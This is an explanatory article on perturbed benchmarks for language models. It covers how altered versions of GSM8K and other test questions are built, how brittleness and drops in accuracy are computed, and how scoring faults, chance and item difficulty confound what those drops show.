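# What perturbed benchmarks show about AI models: robustness to changed questions versus the difficulty of the task

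## What a perturbed benchmark is and what it is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. A perturbed benchmark is a copy in which researchers have changed the names, numbers, wording or layout of the questions, or added a clause. They run the same model on both versions. Most of the models in this literature are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to respond to text with text. When a model does well on the original questions and worse on the altered ones, its original score may have depended partly on the exact form of the questions. Researchers disagree about what else the drop shows. Many conclude that the model lacks the skill being tested, but the comparison measures dependence on form, not the difficulty of the underlying task, and a score can also fall for more mundane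 reasons.

### One problem and five variants

A popular source of questions is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, including about 1,000 held back for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) and estimated that under 2% of the problems contain errors that break them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Sophie is looking after her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and she buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the number of toys to 62. How many balls were in the tube? She already had 31 + 8 + 9 = 48 toys, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls.

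An item is one question together with its scoring rule, and accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. The rule for GSM8K usually checks only the final number. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, scores it by exact match, for example. One draft answer in *From Drafts to Answers* (2025) invents a count of 12 balls, adds it to the 48 and subtracts 60 from 62 to reach 2. The rule marks this answer wrong, but it would also mark a sound solution wrong for a slip in the last subtraction. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the correct number by flawed reasoning, and the rule marks these correct.

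A variant is an altered version of an item. The drop is the accuracy on the original items minus the accuracy on the variants, in percentage points, so a model that gets 90% of the originals and 81% of the variants has a drop of nine points. Five variants of the Sophie problem show how much information the drop can leave out.

| Variant | Change | What the question asks | Answer | Solution steps | Arithmetic load |
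|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | The counts and the total stand in a bulleted list | The same | 14 | The same | The same |
| New names | Sophie becomes Amina, her nephew becomes her cousin | The same, about other people | 14 | The same | The same |
| Larger numbers | 72 blocks, 47 animals, 29 rings, 215 toys | The same, about other quantities | 67 | The same | Heavier |
| Irrelevant clause | Three of the rings are slightly chipped | The same, with one fact to set aside | 14 | The same | The same |
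| Extra step | The balls came in two equal tubes; how many in each? | Something else | 7 | One division more | Slightly heavier |

Surface perturbations, such as typos, paraphrases, new names or a new layout, are meant to keep a problem's meaning, answer and solution steps the same. Structural perturbations change the problem's content through new values, added clauses, or a condition that requires an extra step or a different method.

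A variant in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces Sophie with Winnie and uses the larger numbers. The method is the same (72 + 47 + 29 = 148, and 215 − 148 = 67), but the sums now run to three digits. This matters because Cobbe and colleagues found that arithmetic slips were a common source of error in the models they trained, so they gave those models a calculator. If a test is about turning a story into sums, long addition is an auxiliary demand, meaning work that the test requires but that isn't part of the skill being studied. New values don't have to add much of this work. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) changes only Sophie's total, from 62 to 70, which changes the answer to 22 and leaves the arithmetic about as easy as before.

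Researchers draw the line between surface and structural changes in different places. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as semantics-preserving if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information the solver needs. The clause about the chipped rings passes that test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) likewise groups irrelevant sentences with typos and paraphrases, as changes that preserve the answer. But a reader of this variant also has to decide whether to count the chipped rings, and someone who leaves them out gets 17. The clause changes the content of the question even though the answer stays the same, so it counts as structural here.

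A variant can also combine several structural changes. One in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) adds action figures (twice as many as the blocks and stuffed animals combined), a box of 12 crayons, and a sticker book with nine pages of 13 stickers. It takes eight operations, compared with three for Sophie's problem. The intended answer, 49 balls, depends on counting every sticker as a separate item. A solver who counts the sticker book as one item gets 165, which is hard to call an arithmetic error.

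### Robustness, difficulty, complexity and capability

Task complexity is a property of the task itself. It consists of the number of steps that depend on one another, the search needed to find them, and the knowledge the task assumes. Sophie's problem has three operations, the last of which uses the results of the other two, no matter who is solving it.

Item difficulty is how likely a given solver or population of solvers is to fail the item. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues thought that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in GSM8K. They also estimated that, with ordinary training on worked solutions, their largest model, a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, would need at least a hundred times as much training data to solve 80% of them. Scores have risen a good deal since then, so the items have become easier for models even though their complexity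 has not changed.

Robustness is the degree to which a model's success on an item stays the same across variants that ask the same thing. Brittleness is its opposite, and Romanou and colleagues turn it into a score. They record whether the model is right or wrong on each item in each wording, then split the variance of that record into two parts. One part lies between items, because the model gets some consistently right and others consistently wrong. The other lies within items, because the same item comes out right in one wording and wrong in another. Brittleness is the second part as a share of the whole:

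brittleness = V(within items) / [V(between items) + V(within items)]

Suppose a benchmark has two items, each in two wordings. One model gets the first item right in both wordings and the second wrong in both, so its brittleness is 0. Another model gets each item right in one wording and wrong in the other, so its brittleness is 1. Both models have an accuracy of 50%.

Capability is what a model can do on a class of tasks when the incidental obstacles of a particular test are removed. It can't be observed directly, but a score on one wording of the questions, without a calculator, is evidence of it. A strong or weak model can be either stable or unstable when the questions change, as these invented models illustrate.

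| | Stable across variants | Fragile across variants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Solves the Sophie problem in all ten rewordings, and eight-step problems as well | Solves eight-step problems in plain prose, but loses a third of them when the numbers stand in a list |
| Weak | Does single sums in any wording and fails the Sophie problem in all ten rewordings | Solves the Sophie problem in three rewordings out of ten and rarely manages anything longer |

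A model that fails every variant of every item is perfectly stable. Its drop is zero because its accuracy is 0% on both the original and the changed questions. A small drop is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is also high. The brittleness score is undefined for a model with no right answers, because there is no variance to divide.

### From invariance tests to templates

The method developed in language processing before the current generation of models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check a system's outputs without examining its internal workings. Its tool, CheckList, includes invariance tests, which detect whether a model reacts to irrelevant details by changing those details and counting how often the output changes. Swapping place names in tweets about airlines changed the labels given by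 three commercial sentiment classifiers, programs that label text as positive or negative, in 7% to 21% of cases. These tests need no answer key, so a classifier can pass while being wrong every time. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead tested whether models overlook relevant details. Experts on ten datasets made small edits that typically change the right answer, such as turning two dogs in a picture caption into three. Models scored between 5 and 26 points lower on these contrast sets than on the original tests.

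CheckList already produced many of its cases from templates, sentences with slots to fill, and templates suited word problems very well. A template for the Sophie problem has slots for the names and the four numbers, plus a condition that the total must exceed the sum of the other three. A program can then generate any number of versions. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built 100 such templates from GSM8K. Golsefid lists other tests from the same years that insert irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems, enlarge their numbers or reorder their premises, and one that compares mild and severe changes to competition mathematics problems. Golsefid's own suite draws 4,473 variants from 100 GSM8K problems and grades seven kinds of change by severity. One kind makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to refuse or to flag the problem. When Cobbe and colleagues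 built GSM8K, however, they deliberately avoided problems that share a template or differ only in superficial details, because near-copies would have made the test score less informative.

### What a drop can mean

Researchers commonly infer from a drop in accuracy that the model never had the skill. They argue that someone who understands the Sophie problem can also solve it for Winnie, so a model that solves one and fails the other must have been matching a familiar pattern. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) makes a similar inference from a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring to each problem lowered accuracy by about twelve points, whether or not a model reasoned by default, even though the verified answer and worked solution stayed the same. The study concludes that the reasoning itself degrades. Its evidence does rule out some simpler explanations, since the models did not refuse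 to answer and their answers agreed with the reasons they gave. The models also rated the altered problems as, if anything, slightly easier. But a model's rating is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty, and none of these findings shows how students would have done with the same red herring.

A drop in score on a perturbed benchmark does not by itself establish that a model memorised the original questions, because a drop has at least six possible sources, and several can act at once. The inference is appealing because memorisation does predict a drop. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as near-exact recall that typically survives only small changes of form. Gardner and colleagues were also cautious about success, writing that contrast sets can reveal a mismatch between model and task but cannot confirm a match.

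- Chance. On 100 items, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a score that varies with a standard deviation of three points, so a drop of four means little. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and therefore treat their figure for the effect of wording as an upper bound, with run-to-run noise mixed in.
- Scoring faults. Given the bulleted version, a model replies that there are 14 balls, which makes 62 toys. A scorer that picks out the last number records 62 and marks the item wrong.
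- A changed question. An edit may alter the right answer by accident or leave none that is clear, as with the sticker book. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, had a language model write small edits and then paid crowdworkers, four to a sample, to check that each edit made sense and to label the edited text afresh.
- Lost memorised answers. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall the 14 without doing any sum, while it has to work out Winnie's 67. In that case the original score was too high, and the score on the variants is the more honest of the two.
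- A harder variant. Extra steps, bigger numbers and distracting clauses can cost any solver marks. The remedy is a difficulty-matched control, a set of new items shown to be as hard as the originals by some measure independent of the model under test.
- Real sensitivity to form. The model can do the problem, does it in one wording, and fails it in another that asks the same thing. It has the skill and applies it unreliably.

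Gardner and colleagues tested the objection that edited questions might simply be harder. For four of their ten datasets, they answered at least 100 original items and as many edited ones themselves, and nobody answered edits they had written. On film reviews, the humans' score fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so harder questions cannot explain much of the model's drop. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension set about who or what a phrase refers to, the humans lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so harder questions may explain a fair part of the model's drop. The model's largest drop, 25.7 points, came on DROP, a set about reasoning over numbers in a passage. Gardner and colleagues did not check DROP on humans, although some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps. Those extra steps were probably not the main cause of the drop, because the model scored 67.5 on the edits that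 added them and only 47.3 on edits that rearranged the order of events, against 79.9 on the original test.

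## Typos, layout and paraphrase: measuring sensitivity to wording

A program can generate thousands of surface perturbations, but it is harder to ensure that none of them changes the correct answer, the effort needed to read the question, or the scoring.

### Making and checking the variants

The simplest generators apply a rule at random. Romanou and colleagues use a program that gives each word a 50% chance of typos, so the problem about Sophie might begin "Sohpie is loking aftr her nehpew", which has many more errors than a hurried text message. Other rules in their suite split or merge words with a probability of 30%, delete stopwords (short function words such as "the" and "of"), scatter runs of up to ten spaces through the text, or put five quotation marks before and after it.

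Researchers usually have another language model write the paraphrases. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) built two pipelines to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. In the first, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms, with instructions to keep the meaning and the technical terms. In the second, a parser identified each sentence's subject, object and clauses, a rule chose a transformation that the sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and Llama carried it out. They tested 23 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in subjects from the humanities to the sciences. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with the synonyms and 1.64 with the new sentence structures. They conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

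Their own example of a synonym variant gives some reason for doubt. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The variant changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, so a psychology student who had learned the originals might stumble too. The instruction to keep technical terms evidently didn't always work. On SQuAD, where models copy the answer out of a Wikipedia passage, Kostić and colleagues forbade any change to the answer itself. The gap between the two methods was much smaller there, with 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for syntax on a score that measures word overlap with the right answer.

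The pattern across models fits the same suspicion. On MMLU the larger models lost more (the correlation between size and drop was 0.84), while the smallest, which originally scored 13.3%, lost nothing. If the rewording spoiled 15% of the questions, every model would have to guess among four options on those questions. A model with 85% accuracy would then lose 60 points on them, or nine points overall, which is about what the best models lost. A model that was already guessing would lose nothing. Spoiled questions are a simpler explanation than larger models understanding words less well, but the pattern doesn't prove that the questions were spoiled, since models that had memorised the original wording would also lose more.

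Automatic checks on paraphrases can miss changes in meaning. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had two small models (seven billion parameters each) paraphrase science questions for each other. A program accepted a paraphrase if it wasn't empty, differed from the original and had at least 60% of its length. None of these conditions concerns meaning, and a manual inspection found paraphrases that added or dropped information. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on two sets of about 300 questions.

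Romanou and colleagues used a stronger paraphraser, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found much smaller drops. Among their open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), none lost more than 1.2 points on average when the prompt contained no worked examples, and two gained. Better paraphrases may explain much of the difference. Romanou and colleagues also mention that GPT-4o may have rewritten the questions in a more standard style that is easier for other models.

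Romanou and colleagues took extra care with the four word-level changes most likely to alter meaning: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. To check that the variants met their definition of semantics-preserving, three experts reviewed 35 for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. GPT-5 judged 100 for each combination, 2,400 in all, and found five failures, for a reported preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures occurred where an edit altered wording essential to the logic, such as "greater than", or removed the "of" that related two quantities.

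This figure comes from GPT-5's judgments, which the experts agreed with in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 almost never reported a failure, most of the other 6% were presumably cases in which an expert saw one. If about one variant in twenty had lost a piece of its question, that could account for two or three points of a drop. The judges also assessed only whether a reader could still answer the question, not whether it was as easy to read as the original. When half the words contain typos, deciphering them is an auxiliary demand. A human control like the one Gardner and colleagues ran on their contrast sets would show how much this demand lowers scores.

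### Drops by model and by kind of change

Brittlebench sorts its changes into four groups. Word-level changes affect the spelling, spacing or presence of words. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the syntax or whatever the paraphraser chooses. None of these changes puts the question into a code that the model must first decipher, which would add work to the task.

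Romanou and colleagues applied these changes to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two ask for written answers: GSM8K and HumanEval, where models write short programs that must pass tests. The main comparison covers two commercial models and six open-weight ones, all from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts for these results contained no worked examples.

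| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
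| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Reporting only the worst change makes the drops look larger than is typical. Averaged over all six word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. Claude lost only 0.2 points from extra spaces around punctuation, but 6.5 from long runs of spaces inside the text. The averages over benchmarks are also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word-level drop ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the table doesn't show which of the two is more robust to damaged words.

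Romanou and colleagues argue that commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller open-weight ones. The word-level column supports this, since every model loses between 6.5 and 9.4 points and size makes little difference. The padding column doesn't support it, since the commercial models lose less than two points and the open-weight models lose between five and 22. The study's headline figure, a loss of about 21%, seems to come from the weakest model under a rather odd change. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the padding was five quotation marks at each end. Claude gained about a point when the padding was spaces or blank lines.

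The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos in a prompt rose. Extra spaces and blank lines did little harm even in larger numbers, while quotation marks did more. Combining two changes usually did more harm still. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU score by up to 45 points, and the result depended on which change came first. A robustness score therefore applies only to the changes tested and the strength at which they were applied. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set would raise their brittleness scores.

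When a change lowers some models' scores more than others', it can alter their ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change, and found that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, including those where only two neighbouring models swapped places. They also give the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes, equivalent to a few such swaps, but fell to 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines. Some of the models are only two or three points apart, so chance will produce some of these swaps.

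Kostić and colleagues' rankings changed much less on MMLU, even though synonyms had lowered scores by nearly eight points. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.98 on Kendall's tau, a stricter measure. Their 23 models ranged from 13% to 86% accuracy, so the gaps between many of them were wider, and most of the capable models lost similar amounts. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.93 with synonyms and 0.87 with new syntax. Even a small drop can reverse two models with nearly equal scores if it affects one more than the other, while a large drop that affects all models equally leaves their order unchanged.

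### Stable failures and failures that depend on wording

An average drop doesn't distinguish items that a model always fails from items that it fails only in some wordings. The brittleness score does. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the item and P the wording, Romanou and colleagues split the variance as follows:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y|D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y|D)]

In the first term, E_P[Y|D] is the share of wordings in which the model gets an item right, and Var_D is the variance of these shares across items. It is large when the model always solves some items and never solves others. In the second term, Var_P(Y|D) is the variance of the 1s and 0s for a single item across wordings. If the model gets the item right in a share p of the wordings, this variance equals p(1 − p). It is zero when the model always gets the item right or always gets it wrong, and it peaks at 0.25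 when the model gets it right in half the wordings. E_D averages this variance over the items. Brittleness is the second term divided by the sum of both.

Suppose a model attempts four items in four wordings each, and solves them 4, 2, 1 and 0 times.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right (p) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
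| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The shares average 0.4375, the model's accuracy over all sixteen answers. Their variance is the item variance, 0.137. The last column averages 0.109, which is the wording variance. The two variances add up to 0.246, so brittleness is 0.109 / 0.246 = 0.44.

A second model solves item A in all four wordings and the other three items in none, so its successes are 4, 0, 0 and 0. No item's result changes with the wording, so the wording variance and brittleness are both zero. A ranking by brittleness alone would therefore put this model above the first, even though its accuracy is 25%, compared with 44% for the first model, which also solves item A in all four wordings.

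Wording accounts for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models in Brittlebench. The commercial models have less total variance, and wording accounts for more than a quarter of it. Romanou and colleagues call the rest "item difficulty" and sometimes "task difficulty". "Task difficulty" is misleading because this part of the variance measures how unevenly one model succeeds across the items, whatever the reason. Item D might need eight steps of reasoning, or it might need one fact that this model never learned but another model knows. The calculation doesn't take into account the number of steps, the search or the knowledge that an item requires, so it can't measure task complexity.

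Changes in wording can make models fail even at a task with hardly any complexity. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven models whether a word or number belonged to a short list, as in "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?" They varied the phrasing, the punctuation and the order of the elements across more than 60 million questions. Average accuracy was 98.6%, but Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" was not in a list of Hearts, Clubs and Spades, then got the same question wrong when the last two suits were swapped. Some models did better when the list came before the element in question, and others when it came after.

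Ordinary randomness can also be mistaken for brittleness. The full derivation in Brittlebench has a third term, E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y|D,P)], which measures how much the result varies between runs (R) of the same model on the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues used single runs and assume that this term is close to zero because they made the models' output nearly deterministic. For example, they ran Claude at temperature zero, where a model picks the most probable continuation at every step. Any remaining randomness is counted in the wording term.

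In the extreme case, a model that ignores the wording and answers every question by tossing a coin has an expected brittleness of 0.75 over many items with four wordings each. With more wordings per item, the score approaches 1. Repeating each prompt several times would show that the wording had no effect.

The brittleness score can also rise because a model improves. Suppose the first model learned to solve items A, B and C in every wording and item D in two of the four. Its accuracy would rise to 87.5%, and the number of items that depend on wording would fall from two to one. But its brittleness would rise from 0.44 to 0.57, because the total variance would shrink by a larger proportion than the wording variance.

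Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for MMLU and GPQA, where wording accounts for more than half of the variance. They suggest that many models now have the knowledge these benchmarks test, so the models differ mostly in their robustness to wording. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and models that half-know an answer will also change their answers often, given the link between accuracy and consistency. The score can also understate sensitivity to wording, because it stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

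### Flips that cancel in the average

In the worked example, the model solves two of the four items in both wording 1 and wording 3, so the drop is zero, although the model has lost item B and gained item C. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such prediction flips in newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Before each question they placed about 21,000 characters of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long. Unlike the chipped rings in Sophie's problem, this text contains no facts a reader might try to use, so it counts as a surface perturbation even though it makes the prompt far longer.

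They drew up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it (twice with each of ten texts). The change for each question is the difference between its two success rates.

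The average of these changes is the usual change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the average absolute change instability. Their other measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions where it falls most. Both measures would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect, because two sets of 20 answers differ by chance. They estimated this noise by simulating experiments in which all the answers came from the condition without the text, then subtracted it. The table gives five of their 32 results, in percent for accuracy and in percentage points for the rest.

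| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of gains and losses cancelling out. Each came to about two points on MMLU-Pro, so its average accuracy didn't change, but it lost nearly 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Across the models, the most improved and most degraded tenths of the MMLU-Pro questions accounted for 88.3% of all the change, so accuracy on most questions hardly changed. The average can even rise while many questions get worse, as with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 8.5 points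 higher on GPQA when given pages of gibberish first.

The noise correction seems to underestimate instability. For one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the average change on GPQA is −2.1 points, but the corrected instability is only 1.2. The true values can't be like this, because the average size of the changes can't be smaller than the size of their average. The correction has removed some real change along with the noise, and it has probably done the same, to a lesser degree, to the other instability figures.

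Different models flipped on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the changes for individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, and two models' lists of their 10% most degraded questions overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. If the extra text mainly made hard questions harder, the models should have tended to lose the same ones. Ambiguous wording in the original question didn't predict the flips either. A model's own uncertainty weakly predicted the flips, as questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the text were more likely to change, though in either direction.

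Written reasoning made the answers more stable. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The same technique helped less in Brittlebench. Under typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.38 with it. The models and benchmarks differ, but the gap may also arise because careful reasoning lets a model ignore gibberish in front of the question but doesn't put back a word missing from the question itself.

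Training that makes a model more accurate on plain questions can also make it more sensitive to irrelevant text. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% on MMLU before its final training as an assistant and 78.5% after it. But its worst-tail degradation, the loss on the questions where irrelevant text lowers its score, rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

### Faults in reading the answer

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B shifted by up to 76 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model was a poor guide to how well it worked for another, so comparing models in a single arbitrary format could mislead. A large effect of wording can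 also come from how the answers are scored.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to wording. Many multiple-choice tests ignore the model's written reply. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, such as A, B, C and D, and count the most probable one as its choice. This can go wrong if the model was about to write a full sentence, or if a new layout numbers the options instead of lettering them. Other tests score the written reply, but they often search it for a fixed pattern and miss correct answers in an unexpected form.

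Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of the reply. Under probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model instead compared its written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Rule-based scoring can also work if the rules are good enough. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the model judge's.

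Their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring goes further than their human labels support. Annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all twelve templates. The result was the same every time on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% for GPQA. Requiring the same result across twelve templates is a strict test. Still, the wording changed the result at least once on about one question in four, with no pattern-matching involved in the scoring. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 was consistent on 86% of the checked questions, so its result changed on about one in seven, while its average accuracy hardly moved because the changes cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues later found the same effect in newer models.

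The scoring objection mostly doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' results. A model graded all the responses, so an unusual reply was less likely to be marked wrong just because of its form, and the repeated answers accounted for ordinary randomness. The grader will have made some mistakes, but they would matter only if the extra text made correct replies harder to recognise.

Brittlebench is more exposed to answer-format errors. Romanou and colleagues let models reason freely on multiple-choice questions, but told them to put the final letter between special tags, and a program read only the text between them. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Adding a persona produced a similar result, 16.2%. A model that scores so far below chance is probably failing to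 put a letter between the tags, whatever it knows about the subject. The largest drops in the padding and augmentation columns may therefore reflect trouble following the answer format more than trouble with the questions.

The results on written answers should be read with the same caution. On HumanEval, word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues looked at the programs and found that the models had copied the broken words into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic is right, but the program doesn't run. It is correct to mark such programs as failures, but the drop shows almost nothing about whether the models can solve the programming problem.

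On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.0% to 20.5%. Romanou and colleagues interpret this as unstable reasoning, since the padding had not visibly corrupted the output. But 65% is surprisingly low for this model on school arithmetic, and augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on the same problems by almost 12 points. Both facts suggest that the scoring missed some correct answers even in the original condition. Counting the replies without a readable number would show whether it did.

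Brittlebench does control for unreadable replies in one part, the comparison of Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning. There, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which they couldn't extract an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude's accuracy on the remaining questions fell from 92.0% to 89.2% under the three most harmful word-level changes. In the main results, the same changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from 78.6%. The two calculations weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers explain at most part of this gap. Excluding them still leaves a drop of nearly three points, though this is much smaller than the headline figures.

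Kostić and colleagues found a similar pattern on SQuAD. When they required an exact match with the reference answer, replacing words with synonyms lowered the 23 models' scores by an average of 4.2 points. When they scored similarity of meaning instead, the average drop was 1.8 points. Part of this difference arises because a similarity score gives wrong answers partial credit, so the true effect may lie between the two figures. On MMLU they used only exact matching, and the smallest model's score of 13.3% is again well below what guessing would achieve.

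Hergert and colleagues have the cleanest evidence that models themselves are sensitive to wording. They asked for one-word answers and searched each reply for a yes or a no. The overall error rate was about 1.4%, but only 0.14% of replies contained both words or neither, so roughly nine in ten errors were clear wrong answers to a question that hardly anyone would find difficult.

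## Why models look most fragile on tasks they only sometimes solve

Rewording a question usually lowers a model's score only slightly if the model always solves the original, and can't lower it if the model never does. Most of the drop comes from questions that the model solves only on some attempts. The size of the drop therefore depends on how hard the original questions were for the model as well as on how sensitive the model is to the change.

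### The item response curve

Exam designers have a standard way of separating the solver from the question. In item response theory, every solver has an ability, every item has a difficulty, and both are positions on one scale. The chance p of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success, p, is 50%. Both are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A solver whose ability is two logits above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one two logits below it succeeds 12% of the time. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses this curve to validate a test for students, and *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains how it applies to benchmarks, with language models in place of students.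 "Ability" only summarizes how a model scored, so a model that struggles with the answer format gets a lower ability, whatever its capability.

Now suppose that a perturbation makes every item harder by the same amount s, so that the exponent contains ability − difficulty − s. The slope of the curve at any point is p(1 − p), so for a small shift

drop ≈ p(1 − p) × s

The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the brittleness score, falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to 0.0475 when p is 95% or 5%. The table shows a shift of half a logit.

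| Original success rate (%) | Rate after the shift (%) | Drop (points) | Approximate drop, p(1 − p) × 0.5 | Loss as a share of the original rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 95 | 92.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 38.1 |

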